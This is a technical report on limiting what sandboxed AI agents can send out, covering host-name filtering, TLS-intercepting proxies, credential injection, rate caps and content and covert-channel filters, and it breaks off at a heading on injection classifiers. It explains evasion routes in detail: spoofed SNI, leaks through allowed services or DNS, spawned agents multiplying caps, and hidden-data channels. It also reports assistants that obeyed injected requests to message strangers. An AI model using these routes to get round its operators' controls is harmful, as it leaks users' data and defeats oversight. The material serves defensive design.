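The opening message of an encrypted connection normally carries the host name in a plain-text field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which a server that hosts many sites needs to choose the right certificate. A filter on the route can read this field without decrypting anything and drop the connection if the name isn't on the allowlist.

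Filtering by host name is more precise than filtering by address and is still easy to deploy. The sandbox needs no special certificates, and almost any program that uses TLS works as before. But the filter can read only the host name, not the path, method or data, so it treats a request for a public page the same as the upload of a stolen file to the same host.

The program that opens the connection also writes the SNI field, so it can enter an allowed name while connecting to some other server. A filter can prevent this by looking up the allowed name itself and choosing the address. Even then, the encrypted HTTP request also names the site, and on some shared hosting services the two names can differ. The program can then name one customer's site in the SNI field and receive another's. This is one reason why, as E2B warns, allowing one site on a large content-delivery service may open others.

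A newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the real hostname from the filter. Programs usually get the encryption key through DNS, so an operator who controls DNS can withhold it. The filter can also refuse connections that use the extension.

SNI matters less when a program is configured to use the proxy. The program sends a CONNECT request that states the host and port in plain text. If the proxy allows them, it opens the connection and relays encrypted data in both directions. The proxy controls where the connection goes, but it can't read any more of the traffic than an SNI filter can.

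### Why a read-only rule needs decryption

HTTPS encrypts a request's method, path and body, so a proxy that relays the encrypted data cannot tell a GET from a POST.

Codex's local proxy has a "limited" mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. According to *network proxy*, the documentation that accompanies its code, this mode blocks HTTPS connections unless the operator has turned on decryption. Since nearly all websites use HTTPS, limited mode without decryption blocks most of the web, but this is safer than letting through requests the proxy can't check. The mode also disables SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol, because the proxy can't inspect a SOCKS5 tunnel to see whether an operation only reads data (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*).

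According to another copy of the *network proxy* documentation, HTTPS connections remain tunnels in limited mode. If so, a program could send a POST to any allowed HTTPS host despite the read-only setting. An operator who relies on limited mode should test the installed version by sending a harmless POST to an allowed site.

Rules about URL paths also require the firewall to decrypt traffic. GitHub's Agentic Workflows can restrict an agent to addresses such as `https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues`, but only if the operator enables "SSL bump". Without it, the firewall can only allow or block all of `api.github.com`. GitHub advises enabling it only when URL-level rules are necessary, because it lets the firewall read connections that would otherwise be private.

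### How TLS interception works, and its costs

To decrypt a connection, the proxy impersonates the website. It creates a certificate for the requested host and signs it with its own certificate authority, which the operator has configured the sandbox to trust. The program sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy, and the proxy opens a second one to the real site. The proxy can then read and change the whole request before passing it on.

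An operator can then write very specific rules. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows how a few lines of JavaScript can allow GET requests and log and refuse all others. simedw's proxy allows reads from public code repositories but blocks writes to private ones, which no rule based on host names could do.

The certificates cause the most work. Programming languages look for trusted certificates in different places, and simedw had to set five variables to cover the common cases. If one is missing, some program reports a certificate error, and an agent may respond by switching off certificate checks. Switching them off doesn't open the network, but the unsafe setting can end up in the code the agent delivers. Some programs accept only a particular certificate for their service, so they reject the proxy's certificate whatever the operator does.

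A proxy can also break ordinary work. When a model provider's connection failed in the middle of a streamed reply, simedw's agents would wait indefinitely for the rest. This stopped when the proxy started sending them its own error message. Anthropic says that some package managers, including the JavaScript tool Bun, don't work correctly with the security proxy in front of Claude Code's cloud sessions.

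Interception also creates a secret that must be protected, because anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the sandboxes that trust it. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes how the company creates a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key in a process outside the sandbox, so a stolen key would not work against other sandboxes.

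A proxy that decrypts every connection may still miss a leak, because a program can compress or encrypt a file before sending it. The data then remains unreadable after the proxy decrypts the connection.

### Rules for the calling program

The rules so far apply to the whole sandbox, so a rule that lets Git reach GitHub also lets every script the agent writes reach it. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, can tie a permission to the program that makes the connection. Each rule lists destinations and executable files, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs an AI agent can access*. The proxy allows a connection only if both match, and logs any refusal with the destination, port, program and reason. Where the proxy decrypts traffic, a rule can also specify methods and paths.

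An operator could use this to let only Git reach the company's code server and only the package installer reach a registry. If an injected instruction led the agent to run a script, the script could reach neither host, even though both are open to the sandbox. NVIDIA's page is promotional and reports no tests, but the idea resembles the application firewalls on many personal computers.

The benefit of a per-program rule depends on how much the program can do. Git can upload as well as download. A rule that admits the Python interpreter admits every Python script, and coding agents write a lot of Python. The rule also relies on the program file staying unchanged. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe attacks in which a malicious add-on replaces a trusted tool, so that the agent runs the attacker's version under the old name.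 An operator who uses per-program rules therefore has to stop the agent from changing the program files.

### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

An agent often needs to log in to the services it uses. The simplest method is to put an access key in an environment variable, where any program in the sandbox can read it and send it elsewhere. Cloudflare discusses an alternative where the sandbox holds a token that only proves which job it is running, and exchanges that token for short-lived access. This limits the damage from a theft, but many services don't support it.

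A proxy that decrypts traffic can avoid giving the agent a key. The agent sends its request without the key or with a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy adds the real one on the way out. Cloudflare's central claim, that a program can't leak a key it never had, is sound, although Cloudflare sells this as a feature and its comparison is hardly neutral.

Anthropic calls its version for Claude Code "network secrets". A user stores a key and lists the hosts that should receive it, and Anthropic's proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the virtual machine. The key does not appear in any file or variable inside the machine. Ordinary environment variables don't have this protection. Anthropic normally keeps a user's GitHub token outside the machine too, but if someone sets a GitHub token as an environment variable, every command in the machine can read it.

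The agent can still use the key without possessing it. If a stored key permits deletion, an injected instruction can get the agent to send a delete request, and the proxy will authorise it. The operator needs a key with fewer permissions, or a rule that restricts methods and paths on that host.

Adding keys at the proxy can also prevent another kind of leak. simedw points out that a firewall that allows a model provider's address allows every operation there, with any credential. An attacker could supply their own key and have the agent upload private files to the attacker's account with that provider. simedw's proxy rewrites the login headers of outgoing requests to use the operator's key, which should prevent this as long as the service accepts no other form of login.

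### Traffic that does not pass the allowlist

A product can apply its allowlist correctly and still leave other outbound routes open. For Claude Code's cloud version, Anthropic documents three main exceptions, which apply even when the access level is None.

Connectors use Anthropic's servers, so removing a company's chat service from the allowlist does not stop an agent from posting there through a connector. Anthropic advises turning off any connector the agent doesn't need.

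GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy that limits API requests to attached repositories. The proxy also blocks branch deletions, tag pushes, and downloads of source archives from repositories that aren't attached, including public ones. It blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface completely. A likely reason is that GraphQL sends every query to one address and names the repository in the body, so a rule based on the URL can't separate permitted queries from forbidden ones.

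The exception that operators are most likely to overlook comes from network secrets. When a user stores a key for a host, every session in that environment can reach the host, whatever the access level and whoever started the session, until someone deletes the secret. If the user enters a wildcard, every subdomain becomes reachable. The exception doesn't apply to a short list of hosts, such as public package registries, that never receive stored keys.

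A session at the None access level with one attached repository, a chat connector and a stored key for a billing service therefore has at least three ways to send data out that don't appear in its list of allowed domains. Each has a good purpose, and Anthropic describes them openly. But an administrator who reviews only the access level will misjudge what the agent can reach.

Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in IronClaw, an open-source assistant designed for security. IronClaw restricts the URLs that its sandboxed tools may request, but they still got it to fetch an arbitrary web address. They rate its network filtering as partial and warn that an attacker who finds one channel restricted will choose another.

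### What an allowed service can reach

A proxy controls the connection from the sandbox to a service but not any connections the service then makes. An email provider delivers to any address. A code host may start a build job when someone pushes a change, and the job runs on machines with their own internet access. Other services fetch web pages to translate or preview them. An agent with access to such a service may be able to use the service's connections, and the operator's log will contain only permitted requests to a permitted host.

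Even if every layer works perfectly, an agent can send data out through an allowed host. simedw warns that "Data can still leave through destinations you allow". The host is on the list, the certificate is genuine, and the request may be the kind that the agent needs for its job. AISI's agents, for example, contacted a software maintainer through GitHub, which most coding presets allow.

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source assistants that people control through chat messages: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NVIDIA's NemoClaw. They ran each one in a virtual machine, restored it to a clean state before every attack, and recorded its behaviour with a monitor in the operating system. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Only NemoClaw blocked a request to open an arbitrary web address, but all four assistants complied with a request to message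 a person who had never contacted them. NemoClaw's network filter had to allow the chat service because its own user communicated with it that way.

The researchers mostly used default settings, and all four assistants ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B. In a further test, OpenClaw didn't send the message when it ran on GPT-5.5, but IronClaw sent it with every model they tried. A model's refusal may therefore help, but the filter wasn't what stopped the message.

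To estimate an agent's real reach, an operator has to check what each allowed service can do for the agent's account. Filtering requests by method and path can narrow that reach somewhat. Pirch and colleagues propose filtering by recipient as well, so that an assistant could write to its owner and a few approved contacts but not to strangers on the same chat service.

Other limits have to be set in the service itself. For example, an organisation can require approval before a build job runs, or give the agent an account that can't create public repositories. Anthropic refers users to GitHub's branch protection rules for limits on which branches an agent may change.

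## Rate caps on a single agent and on a group of agents

A rate cap limits how often an agent can contact a website it has permission to reach. A program between the agent and the site counts what the agent does and refuses or delays anything above a set amount. The cap works without having to judge whether a request is malicious, so it limits even a leak that looks like ordinary traffic to a permitted host. However, it can't distinguish theft from heavy legitimate use.

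### What a cap can count

The harm that a cap limits depends on what it counts.

| What the cap counts | Harm it mainly limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Overloaded websites and tools, endless retries | A single request with a very large body |
| Bytes sent | Bulk theft of data | A short secret |
| Bytes received | Bandwidth costs, pages that never end | A small malicious file |
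| Model tokens | The cost of long reasoning and long documents | Traffic from scripts that run without the model |
| Open connections | Long sessions that tie up a server | Many short requests, one after another |
| Distinct hosts | Mistakes or attacks that spread across many sites | Anything sent to one host |

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) explains why one measure is not enough. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool makes many requests, a task that needs a lot of reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open while transferring hardly any data. The post introduces new controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents. The platform includes a gateway, a server through which agents call tools, models and other agents. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists requests, tokens and open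 connections as things the gateway can cap, but does not list bytes or hosts.

Requests are the easiest to count. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) notes that a call counts as one request whether it finishes in 50 milliseconds or streams for 90 seconds. Tokens are harder, because the length of a model's answer isn't known in advance. The gateway deducts an estimate for the input before it sends the call and corrects the total when the answer is complete. If an agent starts several long answers at once, they can exceed the limit before the gateway has counted them. The connection cap limits how many requests are in progress at the same time, although its unit is "connections per second". A cap of 50 allows 50 requests at once, even if each lasts several minutes.

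The effect of a cap on hosts depends on what counts as a host. A program that leaks a secret through DNS lookups can put each piece in a new name under the attacker's domain. A cap on full host names would stop this after a few pieces, but a cap on registered domains would not, because all those names count as one domain. However, an ordinary news page may load images and scripts from dozens of hosts, so a tight cap on full names can break normal browsing. Either cap can stop leaks through lookups only if the DNS resolver applies it too.

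### Token buckets and fixed windows

The token bucket is a common algorithm for capping requests. Its "tokens" are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with the units of text that a model processes. The bucket has a capacity B, the most permits it can hold, and a refill rate r. A program that enforces the cap does the following:

1. It starts the agent with a full bucket of B permits.
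2. When a request arrives, it adds r permits for each unit of time since the previous request, up to a total of B.
3. If the bucket holds at least one permit, it removes one and lets the request through. Otherwise it refuses the request.

The bucket lets at most B + rt requests pass in any period of length t. It holds at most B permits at the start and gains at most rt more during the period, and each request uses one permit.

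Suppose B is 20 and r is 60 a minute. An agent that has been idle can send 20 requests at once and then one a second. In an hour it can send at most 20 + 60 × 60 = 3,620 requests.

A fixed window is simpler. The program counts requests in each clock minute and resets the count every minute. With a limit of 60, an agent can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, for a total of 120 in about two seconds. The token bucket above would allow at most 22 in that time. Over an hour, the two methods hardly differ. Any 60-minute period overlaps at most 61 clock minutes, so the fixed window allows at most 3,660 requests. The choice therefore matters more to a website facing a sudden burst than to a company worried about bulk theft.

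An operator needs to know the burst size, B, to calculate the worst case for a token bucket. AWS's examples give a rate and a period for each limit but no burst size. In *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, Kamino (2026) tested the feature a week after its launch on 6 August, with a limit of two requests a minute. After leaving the gateway idle for a while, Kamino sent requests in quick succession, and fourteen passed in a row. Kamino thinks unused permits had accumulated in a token bucket, and the waiting times in the gateway's error messages fit that explanation. But this was one user's informal test, and counters spread over several servers could produce a similar result.

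If the bucket held 14 permits, the limit would allow 134 requests in an hour instead of the 120 expected from the setting. That is a small excess for an hourly budget, but a fragile service could receive seven minutes' worth of requests at once. Kamino advises watching a new limit for at least a few minutes before deciding whether it works.

### How much data a request cap lets out

By the same reasoning, if one request can carry at most b bytes of stolen data, an agent can leak at most (B + rt) × b bytes in a period t.

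Suppose the agent can send only GET requests, and the proxy allows 1,000 characters of free text in an address. Base64, a common encoding, writes three bytes of data as four characters, so b is 750 bytes. In this illustrative case, with the bucket from the previous example, the agent can leak at most 3,620 × 750 bytes in an hour, or about 2.7 MB. A program could compress a text file first, so 2.7 MB might hold several times as much readable text.

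The formula also gives the minimum time needed to steal D bytes, which is (D/b − B)/r. At the example's rates, a 2 MB customer list takes about 44 minutes and a 1 GB mailbox more than 15 days. A password fits in one request and can leave immediately. Cutting the refill rate to six a minute would increase the time needed to steal the customer list to more than seven hours but would not delay the password.

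A cap therefore protects data roughly in proportion to the data's size. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the traffic in time. AISI's staff stopped the July 2026 runs within an hour of an alert, which would save most of the mailbox but perhaps not the customer list.

The bound also holds only if b is a real limit. If the agent can send POST requests, the body may be far larger than any address. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a default maximum of 6 MB for the data in a tool call. An agent that could fill 3,620 calls an hour with stolen files of that size would send about 21.7 GB. A request cap without a tight size limit therefore does little against bulk theft, and a cap on outgoing bytes limits it more directly. Neither bound holds if the agent has a route that the counter doesn't cover, such as DNS.

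### Byte caps on model weights

AI companies have used byte caps to protect model weights, which are much larger than a mailbox. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) that Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the environments where it keeps weights.

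These controls rely on the large size of the weights. A thief must either copy them slowly or cause an unusual rise in traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic aims to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also required the company to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to problems.

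Anthropic's announcement shows that a major developer considers the method worthwhile, but it gives no bandwidth figures or test results to show how well the method works. Most agents also have no access to anything as large as model weights. Still, the leakage bound helps the defender more when the file is larger, because the file takes longer to copy. At the example's 2.7 MB an hour, a one-terabyte file would take about 42 years.

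### Why a group needs a shared cap

That calculation assumes one agent. A group of 1,200 agents with the same individual caps could together send about 3.3 GB an hour. If each copied a different part of the one-terabyte file, they would finish in about 13 days without any agent exceeding its own caps.

An operator can prevent this by adding a shared cap above the individual ones. Each request then needs a permit from the agent's own bucket and another from a bucket the whole group shares. Suppose the shared bucket holds 200 permits and refills at 600 a minute. The group can send at most 36,200 requests an hour, which at 750 bytes each comes to about 27 MB instead of 3.3 GB. If all 1,200 agents are busy, each gets an average of one request every two minutes. If only ten are busy, each can work at its full individual rate. The shared cap slows the agents little as long as most of them are idle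 at any given time.

Individual caps remain necessary because one faulty agent could otherwise use up the entire shared allowance. AWS gives the example of a group of basic users who share 100 requests a minute. If one user sends 100, nobody else can send any. AWS therefore adds a personal limit of 20 a minute, so it takes at least five users to exhaust the group's allowance. Microsoft similarly lets customers of Azure Databricks, a data platform, limit queries or tokens per minute for an entire model endpoint, and has a separate setting for users.

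The operator also has to decide which agents belong to the group. Some agents can start others to handle parts of a task. If each new agent gets its own bucket and no shared cap applies, an agent can multiply its allowance by starting more of them. The operator can prevent this by attaching the shared cap to the user or task that started the work, so that every agent created along the way draws on the same bucket.

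A shared cap is harder to enforce across several servers. If the cap is 600 requests a minute and ten proxy servers each apply it without sharing their counts, the group can send 6,000. The operator could give each server a tenth of the allowance, but an agent may then hit the limit on one server while the other nine have capacity left. A central counter avoids this problem but adds a lookup to every request. The counter may also fail, so the operator has to decide in advance whether traffic then stops or continues without a cap.

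### How AgentCore ties a cap to an identity

To count an agent's requests, the system needs a way to recognise the agent. The network address is often a poor identifier, because many sandboxes may share an address and an agent that changes its address would get a new allowance.

AgentCore's gateway uses login information instead. The operator chooses one or more "dimension keys", and requests with the same values for those keys share a bucket. AWS allows keys for the target (a service behind the gateway, such as a tool server), the individual tool, the model, the caller's AWS identity, and any claim in the caller's login token (a statement about who the caller is or which role they have).

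An entry then sets the rate for a particular value. In one AWS example, a booking service can receive 100 requests a second. An asterisk covers every other service, and each gets its own limit of 10 requests a second. Named entries take priority over the asterisk.

A gateway can have up to 50 such limits, and a request must pass all that apply, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*. The gateway checks limits with more keys first and stops at the first refusal. It therefore refuses requests over a user's personal limit before checking the group limit, so those requests should not use up the group's allowance.

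A rate limit of zero blocks a caller, tool or model. AWS uses it to reserve certain models for users who are testing them. A zero limit also prevents people who lack permission to use a tool from using up the group's allowance. The gateway checks rate limits before permissions, so without a zero limit, their requests can count against the allowance even though the gateway later refuses them.

AWS also sets its own limits, and the lower of its limit and the customer's applies. By default, AWS allows 200 tool calls a second for each gateway and the same number for the whole account, so adding gateways doesn't raise the total. In the example with 1,200 agents, each sending one request a second through a tool, this limit would let through one request in six and cut the possible leak from about 3.3 GB an hour to about 540 MB. Customers can ask AWS to raise the limit, so it serves to protect AWS's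 capacity more than to provide security.

Several mistakes can leave a caller without the intended cap. If an operator writes an entry for one user and no asterisk entry for the rest, only AWS's ceilings limit everyone else. If the key is a claim that changes with every login token, each new token gets a fresh bucket. When the key is a role claim, a user with two roles can also miss the cap, because AWS treats each combination of roles as a separate value that needs its own entry.

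An agent may call tools either as the user or as itself. If it exchanges the user's login token for one that still identifies the user, the user's limits cover everything the agent does, and all the agents that user runs share those limits. If the agent logs in with its own identity, limits based on the user's identity don't match its requests, so the operator has to write a limit for the agent. That limit stops one agent from exhausting a service, but it doesn't stop one of the agent's users from taking most of the agent's allowance.

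The gateway also fails open. If the rate-limit service is unavailable, or the gateway can't find a key's value, the request goes through. AWS tells customers not to rely on these limits alone as a security boundary. Failing open is reasonable for controlling costs, because a short period without a cap usually does less damage than an outage. But the leakage bound doesn't hold while the counter is down, which is a serious weakness.

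### Traffic that the gateway does not count

AgentCore's gateway can cap only the calls that pass through it, and an agent's own code may have another route to the internet. According to AWS, AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agents, uses a public network with internet access by default. Customers can instead connect the runtime, the code interpreter and the browser to their own virtual network. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* says that all three have no internet access there by default, but the customer can add it with a NAT gateway, which forwards traffic from a private network to the internet.

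A script that opens a website over either of these routes doesn't call the AgentCore gateway, so the gateway's limits should have no effect on it. An operator who wants to cap that traffic needs to count requests on the route itself, for example at a proxy that all outbound requests must use. Anthropic sends the outbound internet traffic of Claude Code's cloud sessions through a proxy whose functions include rate limiting.

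The gateway's limits also cover only a second or a minute, so they can't express a rule such as "no more than 200 searches for this task". AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a separate feature for such rules, with policies based on what an agent has already done in a session. These policies can count actions or add up amounts over periods of up to 24 hours, so an operator could limit searches per task or total spending.

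The count restarts with every new session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a program that can choose a new identifier can reset its own limit. A per-session limit can stop an honest agent from searching forever, but it helps against a hostile one only if software outside the agent's control assigns the identifiers. Even then, the operator also needs to limit how many sessions a caller can start.

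### Caps that protect websites

A cap that looks strict to the operator may still allow enough traffic to cause problems for a website. The token bucket with B = 20 would have let through the whole burst of about 20 requests that Perplexity sent to a small Czech shop. A smaller bucket or a limit of two or three open connections to any one site would have spread the requests out.

Groups of agents are a bigger problem because their individual caps add up. If 1,200 agents need the same popular page, caps of 60 requests a minute each allow a combined 1,200 requests a second to one server. A shared cap for each destination would limit this, but AgentCore's keys can't be used to set one for ordinary browsing, because they can identify a web-fetching tool but not the site it opens. An operator could instead count requests by host in an egress proxy, or cache each page so that several agents can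 read it after one download.

A shared rate cap protects a site only from one operator's agents. If a hundred companies each cap their own agents, the combined traffic can still overwhelm a small shop's site, and none of those companies can see the total. Only the site or its hosting provider can cap the combined traffic, so it is important that agents stop or slow down when a site refuses their requests.

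### Making room for legitimate bursts

The main objection to rate caps is that useful work often comes in bursts. A coding agent may need 300 packages before it can run a test. If the cap starts with 20 permits and adds one a second, the last package would start downloading after about four minutes and 40 seconds. Some installers would time out before then, and a person whose builds keep failing may remove the cap.

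A larger bucket solves this. If B rises from 20 to 300, all the downloads can start at once, and the hourly maximum rises from 3,620 requests to 3,900. The possible leak grows by only about 8%, from 2.7 MB to 2.9 MB, whereas doubling the refill rate would nearly double it. However, a burst of 300 requests may be worse for a website than a steady stream, so a large B is a good choice for a company's own package server or a big public registry, but a poor one for small sites.

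The proxy can also queue excess requests and release them at the permitted rate, so the site never receives a burst and no request fails immediately. *Architecture review*, an unsigned discussion of system design, rejects a steady-rate method of this kind because it never lets a legitimate burst through. A queue also makes the agent wait, and a program with a short time limit may resend its request and lengthen the queue. AgentCore's gateway refuses excess requests instead. Kamino found that the error message gave the limit reached and the number of seconds to wait, in a format that common software libraries can use to retry automatically. Agents in a large group should add a random delay to that time, or they may all retry at once.

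The operator can also set separate caps for known and unknown hosts. Package registries and internal services might get a large bucket, while all unfamiliar sites share one with 5 permits and a refill of two a minute. At 750 bytes a request, the agent could leak at most about 94 KB an hour to unfamiliar sites. This arrangement suits a coding agent better than a research agent, which may open many new sites during normal work.

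A generous cap is safest for known hosts where outsiders can't collect what the agent sends, so public sites such as GitHub don't qualify. Unknown hosts should share one low cap. If each has its own cap, as each unnamed target does under AgentCore's asterisk, an attacker with 100 hosts gets 100 times the intended limit.

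## Content filters on what an agent sends and what it reads

A rate cap can't stop the theft of a password, because a password fits in a single permitted request. A content filter examines what the request contains, so it might stop the theft. It can also examine the page that comes back, which an allowlist and a rate cap do not. Operators can filter at three points, and the data available to the filter differs at each.

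| Point of inspection | What enters the filter | What it decides | Usual response to a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, before the fetch | A host name or full URL | Whether the site's category, its reputation or the origin of the address permits the fetch | Block, or ask the user |
| Outgoing request | The URL, headers and body | Whether the request contains private or hidden data | Block, redact or flag |
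| Incoming page | Text, HTML or a screenshot | Whether the page contains instructions aimed at the agent | Drop the page, stop the task or flag |

Blocking is the safest response to a match and the most disruptive. Redacting removes only the offending part, such as a key, and lets the rest through. Flagging records the match but prevents nothing. Asking a person works only if it happens rarely.

### Web categories and reputation checks

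A category filter looks up a website's subject, such as gambling or social networking, in a database. Microsoft sells one as part of Global Secure Access, which routes a company's internet traffic through Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *How to configure Global Secure Access web content filtering* describes a preview feature that limits a rule to traffic from AI agents. In its example, agents can't open social networks, but employees can still visit them in a browser.

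An administrator can add a condition on the HTTP method, so that the rule applies only to requests that meet both conditions. Microsoft's example rule for preventing agents from changing company data blocks PUT, PATCH and DELETE but not POST, which the command in OpenAI's bug-report example used. An administrator who copies Microsoft's rule may therefore block less than they intended.

Microsoft recognises agents through software on the user's device that reports which process sent each request. Agent-only rules don't work for branch offices that connect without that software, and they require TLS interception for HTTPS traffic. The software doesn't capture IPv6 traffic, which goes straight to the network, so Microsoft tells administrators to make devices prefer IPv4.

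Microsoft originally had an "Unknown" type for traffic it couldn't classify. *Configure Web Content Filtering*, a log of changes to the guide, shows that only "agent" and "non-agent" remain. An agent that the software doesn't recognise presumably now counts as non-agent, so a rule for agents would miss it.

A reputation check looks for sites already identified as harmful. Before Claude Code's WebFetch tool opens a page, it sends the host name to Anthropic, which compares it with a safety blocklist. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the tool doesn't send the path or the page's contents, and it reuses each result for five minutes. The check fails closed, so if a company's firewall blocks Anthropic's server, WebFetch stops working until an administrator allows the server or turns the check off.

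Sending only the host name limits what Anthropic learns, but the check then gives the same answer for every page on a host. A blocklist is also unlikely to include a domain that an attacker registered an hour ago. The check is part of WebFetch, so it shouldn't run when the agent downloads something with a terminal command.

### Rules about where an address came from

To leak data in a URL, an agent normally has to write an address that contains the data. A provenance rule prevents this by letting the agent open only addresses that already existed, regardless of the site's reputation.

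Before an agent loads a URL automatically, OpenAI checks whether that exact URL is in a web index built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If it isn't, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end at an attacker's server.

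Anthropic checks URLs against the conversation instead of an index. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch a URL only if it has already appeared in a user's message, in the result of a tool that the customer runs, or in an earlier search or fetch. Claude can't fetch URLs that it makes up or gets from code it runs in Anthropic's sandbox. The tool also rejects URLs longer than 250 characters.

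Anthropic's rule is more convenient for private links. A user can paste the address of an unlisted document and Claude can open it, whereas OpenAI's index wouldn't contain it. But an attacker can influence a conversation more easily than a web index. Willison (2025), in *10th September 2025*, points out that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, so an attacker's address can satisfy the rule. The agent still couldn't add private data to that address. A tool that returns text the agent wrote would be worse, because any address in that text would then count as already seen.

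Neither rule stops leaks completely, because the agent's choice among permitted addresses can convey information. Suppose an attacker has 1,024 pages in the index, and an injected instruction makes the agent pick one according to the user's data. Each visit can reveal at most 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A GET request with 750 bytes of free text can carry 6,000 bits. The rule cuts the leak per request by a factor of 600, but five visits could still reveal a random eight-character password. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from opening the same URL twice in a session, and acknowledges that some leakage would remain. Anthropic lets developers limit the number of fetches per request, but sets no limit by default.

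OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a check meant to detect when a web address would send information from the conversation to a third party. If it does, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Users can make a better decision when they see the data than when they see only an unfamiliar link.

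These checks cover only fetches that the agent's own tools make. Chat services such as Slack automatically fetch links in messages to show a preview (Willison, 2024, *21st August 2024*). If an agent posts a link that contains private data, the chat service sends the request. Applications that post to Slack can turn off these previews for their messages.

### Known secrets in outgoing requests

Filters for outgoing data existed long before AI agents, under the name data loss prevention (DLP). The simplest kind searches for patterns. Many access keys begin with a fixed prefix and have a fixed length, so a short rule can find them. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, the last of which is a checksum. A random 16-digit number passes the checksum one time in ten, so testing the checksum removes most false alarms from other numbers, such as order numbers.

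When a Claude Code user agrees to share a session transcript, Anthropic redacts text that matches known patterns for keys and tokens before the upload, but leaves source code and file contents as they are. Pattern matching is reasonable for keys, but it can't detect a confidential business plan, which has no pattern to match.

An entropy test can find secrets that look random but have no standard format. It measures how evenly a string uses its characters, with the formula H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is character i's share of the string. A string of one repeated letter scores 0 bits per character, ordinary English text scores around 4, and a long random string drawn from 64 symbols scores close to 6.

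The entropy test is less reliable for short strings. A 13-character string can't score above log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, however random it is, and the ordinary word "configuration" scores 3.2. Among longer strings, file checksums, compressed images and commit identifiers cause false alarms because they also look random. The test may also miss a password made of common words.

Trained classifiers can recognise private information that has no fixed form, such as a description of a customer's illness. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a trained model to mask personal information in about 1.1 million web pages. A language model then replaced identifying details on the pages they kept, and people checked about a tenth of the results.

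Companies can also label documents by sensitivity and let a filter act on the labels. Microsoft offers this for network traffic through Purview, its data-protection service, which can record or block files as they leave. A simpler setting checks only the file type. Rules that cover only files would miss much of what an agent sends, since an agent can type a secret into a form. Administrators can have Purview inspect text as well, according to *Network Content Filtering* (2026), another log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

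Detecting private data, even perfectly, does not establish whether the recipient should have it. An agent that buys groceries, for example, has to send the shop a card number and a home address. The operator therefore needs rules about who may receive private data, or a person who approves the exceptions. Public measurements of how often data loss prevention (DLP) filters err on agents' traffic are hard to find.

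### Messages that may carry hidden data

Data loss prevention (DLP) checks whether a message contains a known secret. An innocent-looking message to an allowed destination can also carry hidden data, which is a separate problem. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents software to address this problem. The software is a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every message must pass. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send.

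No filter can eliminate such leaks, because an agent can convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Metere tries to reduce how much each message can carry. The monitor passes text through ten stages. Some look for secrets and suspicious strings, some rewrite the message into a standard form to remove any data hidden in how it was written, and others control when messages leave. A stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message.

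The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, much like a token bucket. Each suspicious message uses up as many bits as it could be hiding, and when the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. This extends a rate cap from counting requests to estimating the information hidden in them.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them afterwards. If X is the hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the remaining leak is their mutual information:

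I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of x and y. The result is 1 bit if the receiver always recovers the right value and 0 if Y is independent of X.

When every text stage enforced its decisions, Metere measured no remaining leak in any of the text tests. The default setting completely blocked only five of the nine ways of hiding data in a message's content that Metere lists. The other four worked as well as they would have without the monitor, although it logged every attempt. Over a slightly larger set of tests, Metere reports an average reduction in leakage of 60.2% under the default. For one way of hiding data in images, the monitor can only limit the leak, by default to 3 bits per image, because removing the leak entirely would ruin the picture.

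These results show that the monitor defeats the techniques it was built to defeat. Metere tested his own product with his own attack programs, using 20 trials for each text test. He reports no false-alarm rate for ordinary messages, an important omission because full enforcement rewrites what the agent says. Metere acknowledges that strict settings would alter or cancel legitimate code blocks, tables and data files, which is why most stages start in a mode that only logs. Full enforcement would be hard to use with a coding agent, whose output often depends on exact wording and spacing.

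### How well classifiers detect injections in web pages

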